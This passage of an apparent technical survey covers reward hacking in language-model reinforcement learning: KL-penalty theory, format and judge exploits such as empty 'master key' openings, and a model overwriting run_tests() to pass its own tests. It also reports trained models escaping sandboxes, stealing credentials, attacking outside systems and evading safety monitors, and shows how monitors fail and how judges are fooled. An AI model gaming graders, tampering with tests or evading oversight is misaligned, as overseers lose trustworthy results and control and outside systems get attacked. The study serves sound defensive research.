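Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when this can happen. They treat the proxy reward U as the sum of the true reward V and an error X. Their results depend on whether extreme values are heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

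e^(tx) P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

Their first theorem states that if rewards under the reference model are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some other distribution has an average reward as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof raises the probability of rewards above a threshold t to c/t, which adds about c or more to the average. The table shows the cost for c = 10, with a heavy tail in which the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³ and a light one in which it is e^(−t):

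| Threshold t | Share of responses above it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, a policy can make its exploit rarer and more extreme until the penalty almost disappears, whereas with the light tail the penalty stays near 10 nats. Another theorem confirms that with light tails, the gain in average reward must shrink to zero as the divergence does.

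Kwa and colleagues extend the first theorem to language models, assuming that each step only appends the chosen token and that the reward depends only on the finished text. Ordinary preference training meets both assumptions. If the true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence from the reference model, but their true reward is no better than that model's. The formula for the best policy also fails when rewards are heavy-tailed, because the sum Z is infinite for every β. No penalty weight is large enough to give a best policy.

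The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence both grow during training, in which case the true reward might grow too. They also note that this problem can't occur when the reward is bounded, so a checker that gives only 0 or 1 avoids it. Clipping other rewards to bound them can distort the goal. For example, a program that trades shares should take huge losses into account, but a clipped reward would hide their size.

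To find out whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, the researchers tested a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 random token sequences, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. The Llama texts are the more relevant test, because nobody trains a policy that starts from random tokens.

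They also searched directly for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one was so improbable under Llama that a policy writing it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. With the same divergence, a policy could instead give only the best of every 630,000 or so ordinary responses. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so more extreme ones may exist. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

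Light tails alone don't guarantee a good result. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the true reward and the error are both light-tailed, the true reward has no upper bound and the error is independent of it. They accept that independence probably fails in practice. In their counterexample, the proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. The highest proxy scores then go to middling responses whose errors inflate their scores, so even extreme selection yields a true reward of no more than about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the distributions it specifies give 1.) Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall, even though the reward models Kwa's team tested appear light-tailed.

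### Penalising the chi-squared divergence

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose replacing the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, the average of π/ρ − 1 over the policy's responses. KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared grows with the ratio itself. For the policy that writes a one-in-a-million response 1% of the time, KL is 0.08 and chi-squared is about 100. In the heavy-tailed example with a threshold of 1,000, KL is 0.15 and chi-squared is about 100,000, so the policy can no longer keep the penalty small by making the exploit rarer.

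Their theorem limits how far the true reward can fall. If the proxy has a correlation of c with the true reward under the reference model, and both gains are in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/c) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²) )

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward has risen by 2. If chi-squared is 4, the true reward has risen by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1. If chi-squared is 25, the bound is −1.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The theorem requires a finite variance, which some heavy-tailed rewards lack. Developers can also only estimate the correlation.

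The researchers trained a language model against a small reward model and treated a larger one as the true reward. They also used simulations, including one in which a policy gives insulin to a diabetic patient and the proxy puts too much weight on the drug's cost. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, at the best weight for each penalty:

| Penalty | Language model | Insulin (thousands) |
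|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on states and actions | as on actions | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | as on actions | −47.6 |
| Reference policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 |

For the language model, using either penalty rather than none mattered far more than the choice between KL and chi-squared. Chi-squared led KL by 0.13, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.27 between seeds under KL. Results under chi-squared varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The larger reward model is also an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, since Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack it too.

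In the insulin simulation, the larger difference came from whether the penalty compared the policies' actions or the states they reached. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy's actions, but the patient's glucose gradually drifts out of the healthy range. Penalties on states detected this drift. The two comparisons are equivalent when a language model writes a single response, but they differ when it takes many steps with tools or talks with a user over several turns. A penalty that works for single responses may therefore miss gradual drift in an agent.

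### How recent recipes estimate the penalty or drop it

As Lambert explains, PPO-style preference training subtracts the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. When the penalty is in the reward, its estimate is a fixed number that makes the sampled tokens more or less likely. When it is in the loss, the program differentiates the estimate itself, and the gradient can be wrong on average even if the estimate is right on average.

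Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the combinations on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and fresh samples from the current policy:

| Estimate and position | Correct average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | No | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | No | Stable |

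K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero only when the sampler can draw every token. In that case, it adds noise without limiting the policy's drift. While a minimum length rule forbids the end token, each update makes the sampled tokens less likely and the end token more likely, which leads directly to the negative-KL exploit.

GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues write out its average gradient, which at each token is the gradient of KL(ρ‖π), the divergence measured in the opposite direction from KL(π‖ρ). It mainly penalises the policy for abandoning what the reference model writes, and penalises new behaviour much less. Suppose the policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to one in two and scales the others down by the same factor. KL(π‖ρ) is then 6.2 nats, but KL(ρ‖π) is only 0.7. K3 in the loss may therefore do little to prevent an exploit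 that the reference model almost never writes, even when training is stable.

Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training subject. *What Broke & Why* likewise recommends putting the penalty in the reward until software libraries correct the K3 version. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead combines K3's value with K2's gradient, which is correct when the samples come from the current policy.

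GRPO often makes several updates from one batch, so its later updates use samples from an older policy. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that K3 should then be weighted by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adopts this correction. A similar weight would also remove most of the false bonus in the minimum-length example, provided the program recorded the probabilities the sampler used. The policy gives each sampled token 1% of the probability that the restricted sampler does, so the bonus would fall from 0.45 to 0.0045.

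Many developers have dropped the penalty. Hugging Face's guide lists a β of 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2, and zero for DAPO, Dr. GRPO and three other recent methods. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long outputs, also omits it, following *DAPO*. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero because its policy has to learn to answer quickly or stop reasoning early. The starting model rarely does either, so a penalty for drifting from it would discourage the behaviour the training is meant to teach.

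At a β of 0.001, the penalty deters few exploits. If the program subtracts it from a reward of 1 for a correct answer, an exploit that the reference model writes once in a million needs a reward advantage of only 0.014 to outweigh the penalty. Removing such a small penalty therefore gives up little protection against a faulty answer checker.

The penalty can still help in other ways. In *APO* (2025), which trains models on text and images, a policy without the penalty did better on a reasoning benchmark for most of the run, then declined as it forgot earlier knowledge. The policy with the penalty improved more slowly but consistently scored higher on general benchmarks. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without the penalty collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task. In those experiments, however, the penalty compared the policy with the recent version that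 had generated the samples, so it slowed each round's change without tying the policy to a fixed starting point. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can stabilise training on samples from much older versions of the policy.

A developer who removes the penalty should test abilities that the reward does not cover, because the model can lose them while its reasoning score keeps rising.

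## Format rules, automatic graders and penalties for cheating

A developer who drops the KL penalty relies more heavily on the grader. Some graders check only the form of a response, and others use a language model or software tests to judge it. All of these kinds can give a high score to a response that does not do the task.

### What a format check accepts

A program has to find an answer before marking it, so developers often reward a policy for formatting its answer clearly. One common check looks for a pair of tags around the reasoning, followed by the answer. Another looks for \boxed{}, the LaTeX command that draws a box around a final result.

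Neither check tests the content inside the markers. If the pattern allows any text between the tags, including none, an empty reasoning block passes. Similarly, \boxed{0} passes the box check on every problem, and an empty box passes if the program looks only for the command. When format and accuracy have equal weight, as in DeepSeek-R1's reward, a wrong answer in the right format can score as much as a correct answer in the wrong format.

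This incentive is strongest early in training. Once every response in a GRPO group has the tags, the format reward cancels out and no longer affects the policy. Only the accuracy reward can discourage an empty reasoning block, and only on problems where reasoning changes the answer.

### A floor that makes further faults free

Some rewards combine a format penalty with others and then stop the total from going below zero. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* used such a reward to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME 2025 problem, whose answer is 117. A 32-billion-parameter language model checks each response for five steps of the solution, worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25. A final box containing 117 earns 1 regardless of the steps. A box containing 118 earns 0.6, because a solver who counts one solution twice gets that number. The total is

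r = max(0, base − 0.3 · loop − 0.5 · unboxed)

where *loop* is 1 if the response reasons in circles without reaching the right answer, and *unboxed* is 1 if it does not end with a box. The researchers added the loop penalty because policies often repeat early steps that have already earned partial credit.

The table gives the reward for responses that do not reach 117 or 118:

| Steps completed | No fault | Loops | No box | Loops and no box |
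|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First three | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First four | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

A response that completes three steps and then loops has already reached the floor, so leaving out the box doesn't change its reward. Without the floor, the omission would lower the reward from −0.10 to −0.60. The floor also cancels credit for progress. An unboxed response gets no reward for its first four steps, the same as random text, although partial credit was meant to help the policy learn before it could solve the problem. If every response to a prompt scores zero, training doesn't push the policy to stop looping or to add the box.

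Removing the floor would fix this, because an algorithm that subtracts a baseline works just as well with negative rewards. A developer could also multiply the base score by 0.7 for a loop and by 0.5 for a missing box. A three-step response would then score 0.20 with no fault, 0.14 with a loop, 0.10 without a box and 0.07 with both faults.

The paper does not report how often responses looped or lacked a box, so there is no direct evidence that the floor caused trouble. The floor clearly did not prevent learning, since the model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training and 92.2% afterwards. After training with a reward for the correct answer alone, it solved the problem in 10.2% of attempts.

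The partial credit for 118 may have mattered more. The researchers also trained a version of the model they had first taught to avoid the correct solution. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, although it never gave the right answer. They conclude that it had relearned the intermediate steps, but a model could also average 0.6 by putting 118 in a box with no reasoning. Its later responses must rarely have looped or lacked a box, because a wrong response reaches 0.6 only if it incurs no penalty.

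A floor on the score can be useful if it keeps successes above failures. In the film-quotation task from the same paper, a response that contains the quotation scores max(0.5, 1 − s/n), where s is the number of surplus tokens and n is the length limit. Any other response scores 0. Once the surplus reaches half the limit, more surplus tokens don't lower the score, but a response with the quotation still scores higher than one without it.

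### Empty openings that a judge accepted

Exact-match programs can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form, and they cannot mark open-ended answers. Many developers therefore give a language model the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and ask whether the response matches the reference. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a training run with such a judge collapsed.

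They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while its divergence from the reference model rose sharply. They then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. Its entire response was "Thought Process:" in 94% of cases and "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3%. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct.

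At that acceptance rate, the empty opening earns more reward than trying to answer, unless the policy can answer about 90% of the questions. The run used a KL penalty with β = 0.01. By the earlier formula, if the reference model would give an opening as its complete response once in a million times, a reward advantage of only 0.14 is enough to make it as common as ordinary responses. The penalty was too weak to prevent the collapse, although the logged divergence would have revealed it.

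Zhao and colleagues then tested ten existing judges with ten empty responses, which they call master keys. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. Every acceptance is an error, because none of the responses contains an answer. The instructions for the general-purpose judges told them to reject any solution that was unclear or incomplete.

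The table shows some of the results, and its last rows cover two judges that the researchers trained themselves. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for any single empty response on any one benchmark. Agreement with people is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted | Worst case | Agreement with people |
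|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

A judge's agreement with people is a poor guide to whether it will make these errors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted more than four times as many empty responses. The researchers measured agreement on ordinary attempts at the questions, which rarely include empty responses such as a single colon, so a judge can pass this test and still fail in training.

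A larger judge is not necessarily safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had good agreement and few false acceptances, but the false acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and compare the reference with their own answer, overlooking the response. When they tested this by removing the question from the judge's input, false acceptances by the 72-billion-parameter model fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a set of harder mathematics problems. On a general-reasoning benchmark they fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete. Leaving out the question is an easy fix for mathematics, but on other subjects the judge may need it to tell whether two answers are equivalent.

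Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five judgements did not reliably help. It lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Repairing the judge

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues trained judges on examples of empty openings. They started from 160,000 judged responses that other researchers had released. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a worked solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it incorrect. A typical example is a statement that the solver needs to find the mode, median and average of some donations. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on all 180,000 examples to make the Master-RM judges. None of the ten test responses appeared in the added data.

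Comparing Master-RM-7B with Multi-sub RM helps show what the extra examples achieved, because both started from the same model and Multi-sub RM was trained only on the original 160,000 examples. Ordinary training as a judge had already cut false acceptances from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra examples cut them further to 0.1%, and lowered the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. They did not make the judge noticeably worse at its normal work. On one public test of judges, Master-RM-7B scored 94.5% and Multi-sub RM 95.0%. On a harder version, they scored 84.4% and 82.5%.

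The repaired judges have passed a test on a fixed list of phrases, but training would expose a judge to new phrases, and Zhao and colleagues report no training run that used a repaired judge. They did a simple search for sentences similar in meaning to the known ones and found that GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." for half of the GSM8K questions. They also suggest studying phrases that usually come at the end of reasoning, such as those that announce a check, which the added examples do not cover. The judges in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates may not apply to current models.

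A program could reject any response without a final answer before the judge sees it. That would block all ten phrases, but the policy could pass the filter by writing \boxed{0}, and the judge would again have to detect that the answer was wrong.

### Passing tests instead of writing correct code

For programming tasks, the grader usually runs the policy's code against a set of tests. Passing the tests is a proxy for correct code, and a policy can pass without solving the problem by hard-coding the expected outputs. If its code runs in the same environment as the tests, the policy may also be able to change the tests.

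One group of researchers built a training environment with this weakness. They trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode and tested it on another 113. A function called run_tests() checked each solution. The prompt included the function's name but not the fact that a solution could replace it by defining another function with the same name. The researchers counted a response as cheating if it passed its own tests but failed the real ones.

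Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of responses. Each training step used 256 responses, so at that rate an attempt would occur about once every four steps. These rare attempts were enough for every run without a countermeasure to learn to cheat within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, the model cheated on 79% of test problems and in another 14% solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway. The researchers changed the function's name for the evaluation, so the model had not simply memorised the name. Some of its replacement functions did nothing, some printed results without checking them, and some tested only the examples in the problem statement.

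Models trained without the loophole almost never cheated. Closing the loophole is therefore the best solution, provided the developer knows about it.

### Penalties compared with screening

Developers who suspect that loopholes remain can use a monitor to flag cheating. They can then penalise flagged responses by subtracting reward, or screen them out of the group so that they do not affect the update. The LeetCode researchers compared both methods, using three random seeds for each combination of method and monitor.

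Both methods worked when the monitor always recognised cheating. The penalty kept cheating near zero and screening allowed 0.9%. Both also produced models that programmed better than those trained without the loophole, a result the researchers could not explain. Cheating rose slightly under screening because solutions that were correct but also replaced the tests did not count as cheating, so they stayed in the group and earned full reward. Training therefore reinforced replacing the tests, which led to some full cheating.

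Because real monitors make mistakes, the researchers simulated less accurate ones by reversing some of the perfect monitor's verdicts. They also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe was right only about 80% of the time, but no run learned to cheat when it was used as a penalty. When it was used for screening, one run in three learned to cheat. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85–95% of the cheating and still gave some protection as a penalty. When it was used for screening, two runs in three learned to cheat.

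Across all monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four of 15 screening runs and one of 15 penalty runs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In most runs, cheating was either suppressed completely or spread to 40–60% of responses, so a developer who tried only one seed could draw the wrong conclusion about either method.

The one failed penalty run used a monitor with 90% accuracy, and its rewards explain the failure. A response earned 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting, and the penalty was 3. A cheating response therefore earned 0.5 if the monitor caught it and 3.5 if it did not, for an average of

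0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but wrong response earned 0.5, so cheating earned more on problems the policy could not solve. Suppose the policy solves a problem honestly with probability s. Ignoring false alarms, honest work earns 0.5 + 3s on average, which exceeds the 0.8 from cheating only if s is above 10%. If the monitor also flags 10% of honest responses, honest work loses 0.3 on average, and s has to be above 20%.

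A penalty of 4 would reduce the average reward for cheating to −0.1, below that of an honest failure. If we ignore false alarms and the monitor catches a share c of cheating, the penalty must exceed 3/c to make cheating worse than failing. A penalty equal to the reward for passing the tests is therefore too small if the monitor misses any cheating. But a larger penalty also does more harm when the monitor flags honest work.

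Screening fails differently from a penalty because it removes the caught cheats, so they can't offset the advantage of any cheat the monitor misses. In a group of 16 responses to a hard problem, 12 might cheat and four fail honestly. If the monitor misses one cheat, screening removes the other 11, leaving one response with a reward of 3.5 and four with 0.5. The missed cheat then has an advantage of +2.0. Under a penalty of 3, it has an advantage of +3.9, but the 11 caught cheats have −0.26 each, so the total advantage for cheating is only about +1.0. In one screening run, the monitor removed more than half of the responses, and the cheating it missed soon dominated the updates.

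False alarms damage programming skill under both methods. A penalty teaches the policy to avoid whatever the innocent solution did, while screening only discards the solution. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved 2.3 percentage points more of the test problems than models trained with a penalty (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). A penalty seems better when preventing cheating matters most, and screening seems better when the monitor raises many false alarms, but the evidence comes from one small model and one loophole. Penalising what a monitor reads can also teach a policy to conceal its cheating.

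### How learned cheating spreads to other behaviour

Cheating on programming tests can change how a model behaves on other tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom's *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* summarises a 2025 result from Anthropic researchers, who found that models that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments became more broadly misaligned. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes one example, in which the model produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid detection.

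Further training on human feedback only partly corrected the problem. The model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned on programming tasks. The feedback training had used ordinary chat prompts, and more varied prompts worked better. Preventing the cheating also worked.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, studied the same effect at a larger scale. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models in 80 production environments that they knew a policy could cheat. They intended the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, to approximate what ordinary training might produce if Anthropic had not worked to prevent cheating.

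In simulated cybersecurity tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, the instructions prohibited attacks on targets outside the test, but the model attacked outside infrastructure even after describing it as real. The model it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack. In other tests, Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its own reward, gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring.

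Hacker-Opus misbehaved when there was a grader to satisfy, and its chain of thought showed a strong desire for a high score. It appeared aligned when no grader was apparent and misbehaviour offered no reward. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation, sabotage of research or an interest in reward beyond the current task. OpenAI calls behaviour like Hacker-Opus's reward-seeking, meaning that a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. According to OpenAI, training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward.

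Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that cheating in training may have contributed to recent incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems. The comparison with the starting model supports this, but does not by itself separate the effect of cheating from the effect of further reinforcement learning. The researchers also deliberately chose training environments with loopholes, so Hacker-Opus probably cheated far more during training than a released model would have.

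### Giving a model permission to cheat

The instructions a model receives during training affect whether cheating spreads. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. For example, to stop a model from learning to cheat on tests, they tell it during training to "hard-code the solution to pass the tests", then leave that instruction out when they use the model. This reduced how much of the unwanted behaviour the model learned in four supervised training settings.

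Anthropic researchers applied the idea to reinforcement learning by telling the model that cheating was acceptable in the training environment. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to misbehaviour elsewhere. The Decoder reports that strict instructions against cheating made sabotage and lying more likely. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against its instructions learns to disregard instructions, while a model with permission to cheat learns only that cheating is appropriate when someone asks for it.

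The LeetCode researchers tested whether permission to cheat also makes models cheat less once the instruction is removed. Models from some runs rarely cheated afterwards, while others cheated almost as much as if they had never had the prompt. The prompt that best prevented cheating told the model that its sole objective was to pass the tests and described the loophole, but it also reduced programming performance the most. These results don't contradict Anthropic's, which concern the spread of misbehaviour to other tasks. A developer who uses permission to limit that spread may still end up with a model that cheats on tests.

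Qi and colleagues therefore recommend inoculation prompting for any cheating that gets past other defences, such as searching environments for loopholes and monitoring training transcripts. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

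## Detecting exploits during and after training

Developers have to notice an exploit before they can close the loophole behind it. The easiest evidence to obtain is in the training logs, which every run already produces. Other methods need a held-out test, the internal state of a reward model, many extra samples from the policy, or a set of tasks with planted loopholes.

### Training logs

A falling loss is a good sign in supervised training, but Hugging Face warns that the loss is less informative in reinforcement learning, where it can fluctuate while the model improves. It recommends watching the average reward and the KL divergence first. An exploit can raise the average reward with little change in the divergence, so developers also need to track each part of the reward separately.

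Hugging Face's PPO software logs the reward model's score, the KL penalty and the difference between them as separate curves. Its GRPO software logs the average and spread of each reward function's scores, the minimum, average and maximum response length, and the share of responses cut off at the length limit, according to its documentation, *GRPO Trainer*.

The log below is invented. Its total reward is the grader's score minus a repetition penalty and a KL penalty. The last column gives accuracy on problems not used in training.

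| Step | Grader's score | Repetition penalty | KL penalty | Total reward | Average tokens | Cut off at the limit | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 600 | 2% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 700 | 3% | 47% |
| 200 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 1,300 | 9% | 45% |
| 300 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 1,900 | 21% | 38% |

The total reward rises throughout, and fastest in the last 100 steps, but held-out accuracy peaks at step 100. Of the final gain of 0.19, the grader's score contributes 0.11 and the shrinking repetition penalty 0.10, while the KL penalty subtracts 0.02. The policy has probably started to reword its filler instead of cutting it, since its responses grew by 600 tokens. A developer who plotted only the total reward would choose the checkpoint from step 300, the least accurate of the four.

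Most signals also have an innocent explanation:

| Signal | Exploit it can reveal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One component supplies most of the gain | The policy satisfies a format or length rule and neglects the task | The policy is learning the format first |
| Length rises but held-out accuracy does not | Padding | The batch contains harder prompts |
| Length falls sharply | Skipped reasoning, or an empty opening that fools a judge | The policy has dropped needless checks |
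| Repetition score rises | Loops | More algebra or code |
| Repetition score falls but length does not | Reworded filler | More varied and useful text |
| More responses reach the limit | Running on to earn a length reward or avoid a penalty | The limit is too low for the problems |
| KL estimate stays below zero | A false bonus from restricted sampling or padding tokens | None, although a single small batch can dip below zero by chance |
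| KL estimate jumps | A switch to text the reference model hardly ever writes | Rapid learning of an unfamiliar task |

The sign of the KL estimate is useful only with some estimators. Hugging Face's GRPO software uses K3, which can't be negative, so faulty sampling would show up as an unusually large positive value. By default, the software sets β to zero and doesn't log the divergence, so a developer who wants this signal has to calculate it separately.

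Average length can mislead when many responses reach the limit. Suppose finished responses average 1,000 tokens and the limit is 4,000. If the share of responses cut off rises from 5% to 30%, the overall average rises from 1,150 tokens to 1,900, although finished responses are no longer than before. Hugging Face therefore logs the length of finished responses separately. The program also has to measure the text the policy would write without a cut-off, since CoRe's 30-token cut-off hid how long its rewrites would have been.

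Another GRPO log records how many responses are in groups where every reward is the same. This number rises when the policy solves the easy problems on every attempt, and also when every response in a group uses the same successful exploit.

Responses can get longer without being padded. Late in training, Xin and colleagues' policy lengthened its responses by an average of 14.0% while its average accuracy improved by 10.5%. Tracking length alone could not have distinguished that run from a failing one.

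### The repeat score in conditional reward modelling

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which gives the policy more feedback than a single score at the end. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B against several such models and used a repeat score to track what went wrong.

Their program first converts the response to lower case and removes code blocks and formulas. It then calculates the n-gram ratio used in repetition penalties for runs of two and three tokens, and takes the larger value:

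repeat score = max(1 − D_2/T_2, 1 − D_3/T_3)

Here D_n is the number of distinct runs of n tokens and T_n is the total number of runs. For "We should check the answer again" written twice without punctuation, the two-token value is 5/11 = 0.45 and the three-token value is 4/10 = 0.40, so the score is 0.45. The two-token value always sets the score, because every repeated three-token run contains two repeated two-token runs. Ordinary phrases such as "of the" also recur more often in longer texts, so developers should compare the score with that of good responses of similar length.

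Removing formulas prevents ordinary algebra from raising the score, but it also hides a loop made entirely of formulas.

The reward rose quickly while accuracy fell under both an ordinary process reward model and PQM, which learns to rank steps. Responses became very long, and the repeat score approached its maximum. One response to a question about 900 residents and their possessions switched to an unrelated problem about the values of a function, then kept repeating its wording.

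Zhang and colleagues' own method, conditional reward modelling (CRM), estimates h, the probability that a step is the first to make the right answer unreachable. The reward for the step is

r = log(1 − h)

Suppose the estimated probability of an error, h, is 0.1, 0.2 and 0 for three steps. The rewards, r = ln(1 − h), are then −0.105, −0.223 and 0. They add up to −0.329, the natural logarithm of 0.72, which is the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. Since r is never positive, an extra step cannot raise the total. An ordinary process reward model gives a plausible step a positive score, so repeating the step can earn more.

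| Training reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 71.6% | 10.0% |
| PQM | 72.0% | 13.3% |
| Correct final answers only | 76.2% | 30.0% |
| CRM | 77.8% | 43.3% |

The AIME results come from one attempt at each of 30 problems, so CRM's lead over the reward for correct answers is a difference of four problems. Its lead over the other process reward models is more convincing because it also appears in the training curves.

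The repeat score would probably not detect a different exploit in the same study. When the researchers took the logarithm of the other models' step scores, or used 1 − h instead of log(1 − h), response length collapsed and the policy stopped checking its work. All three variants scored 71.4% on MATH-500. Very short responses have little room for repetition, so a developer who checked only for repetition could have thought these runs were healthy.

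### Comparisons at equal length

A developer who suspects that a grader favours a property, such as length, can compare the old and new models' scores on responses that have the same amount of it. Suppose the grader gives both models an average of 40 points for answers under 200 tokens and 60 for longer ones. If the old model writes short answers 80% of the time and the new model 20%, the new model averages 56 points and the old one 44, although neither does better within either length band.

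Singhal and colleagues used this method to separate the effect of length from other changes. It needs enough old and new answers in each length band. It can also underestimate real progress, because adding a missing step makes some answers both longer and better. The comparison therefore shows how much of the gain is associated with length, but not whether the extra text is useful.

The same comparison works for other properties. A developer can sort responses by repetition score or number of headings, or compare only those that finished before the limit.

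AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which a language model chooses between two answers to a general instruction. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) added a statistical version of this control. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model being tested, the difference in length between the two answers and the difficulty of the instruction. It then estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. This made it harder for developers to raise a model's ranking by prompting it to write longer answers.

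The length correction did not protect the judge from other exploits. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same response to every instruction. The response contained text designed to make the judge misidentify which answer it was reading, and it won 86.5% of comparisons after the length correction. The researchers wrote this text deliberately, so the result is not evidence that training would find it.

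### Outliers inside a reward model

Some exploits leave length and repetition unchanged. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) looks for them in the internal representation of a reward model called InfoRM. During training, InfoRM learns to represent each response as a list of numbers, z, that keeps information useful for predicting people's preferences and discards other information about the text.

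The method needs this reward model, responses from the policy before reinforcement learning and responses from the policy in training. A program first calculates the average μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the earlier responses. It then measures how far each new response lies from them with the squared Mahalanobis distance

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

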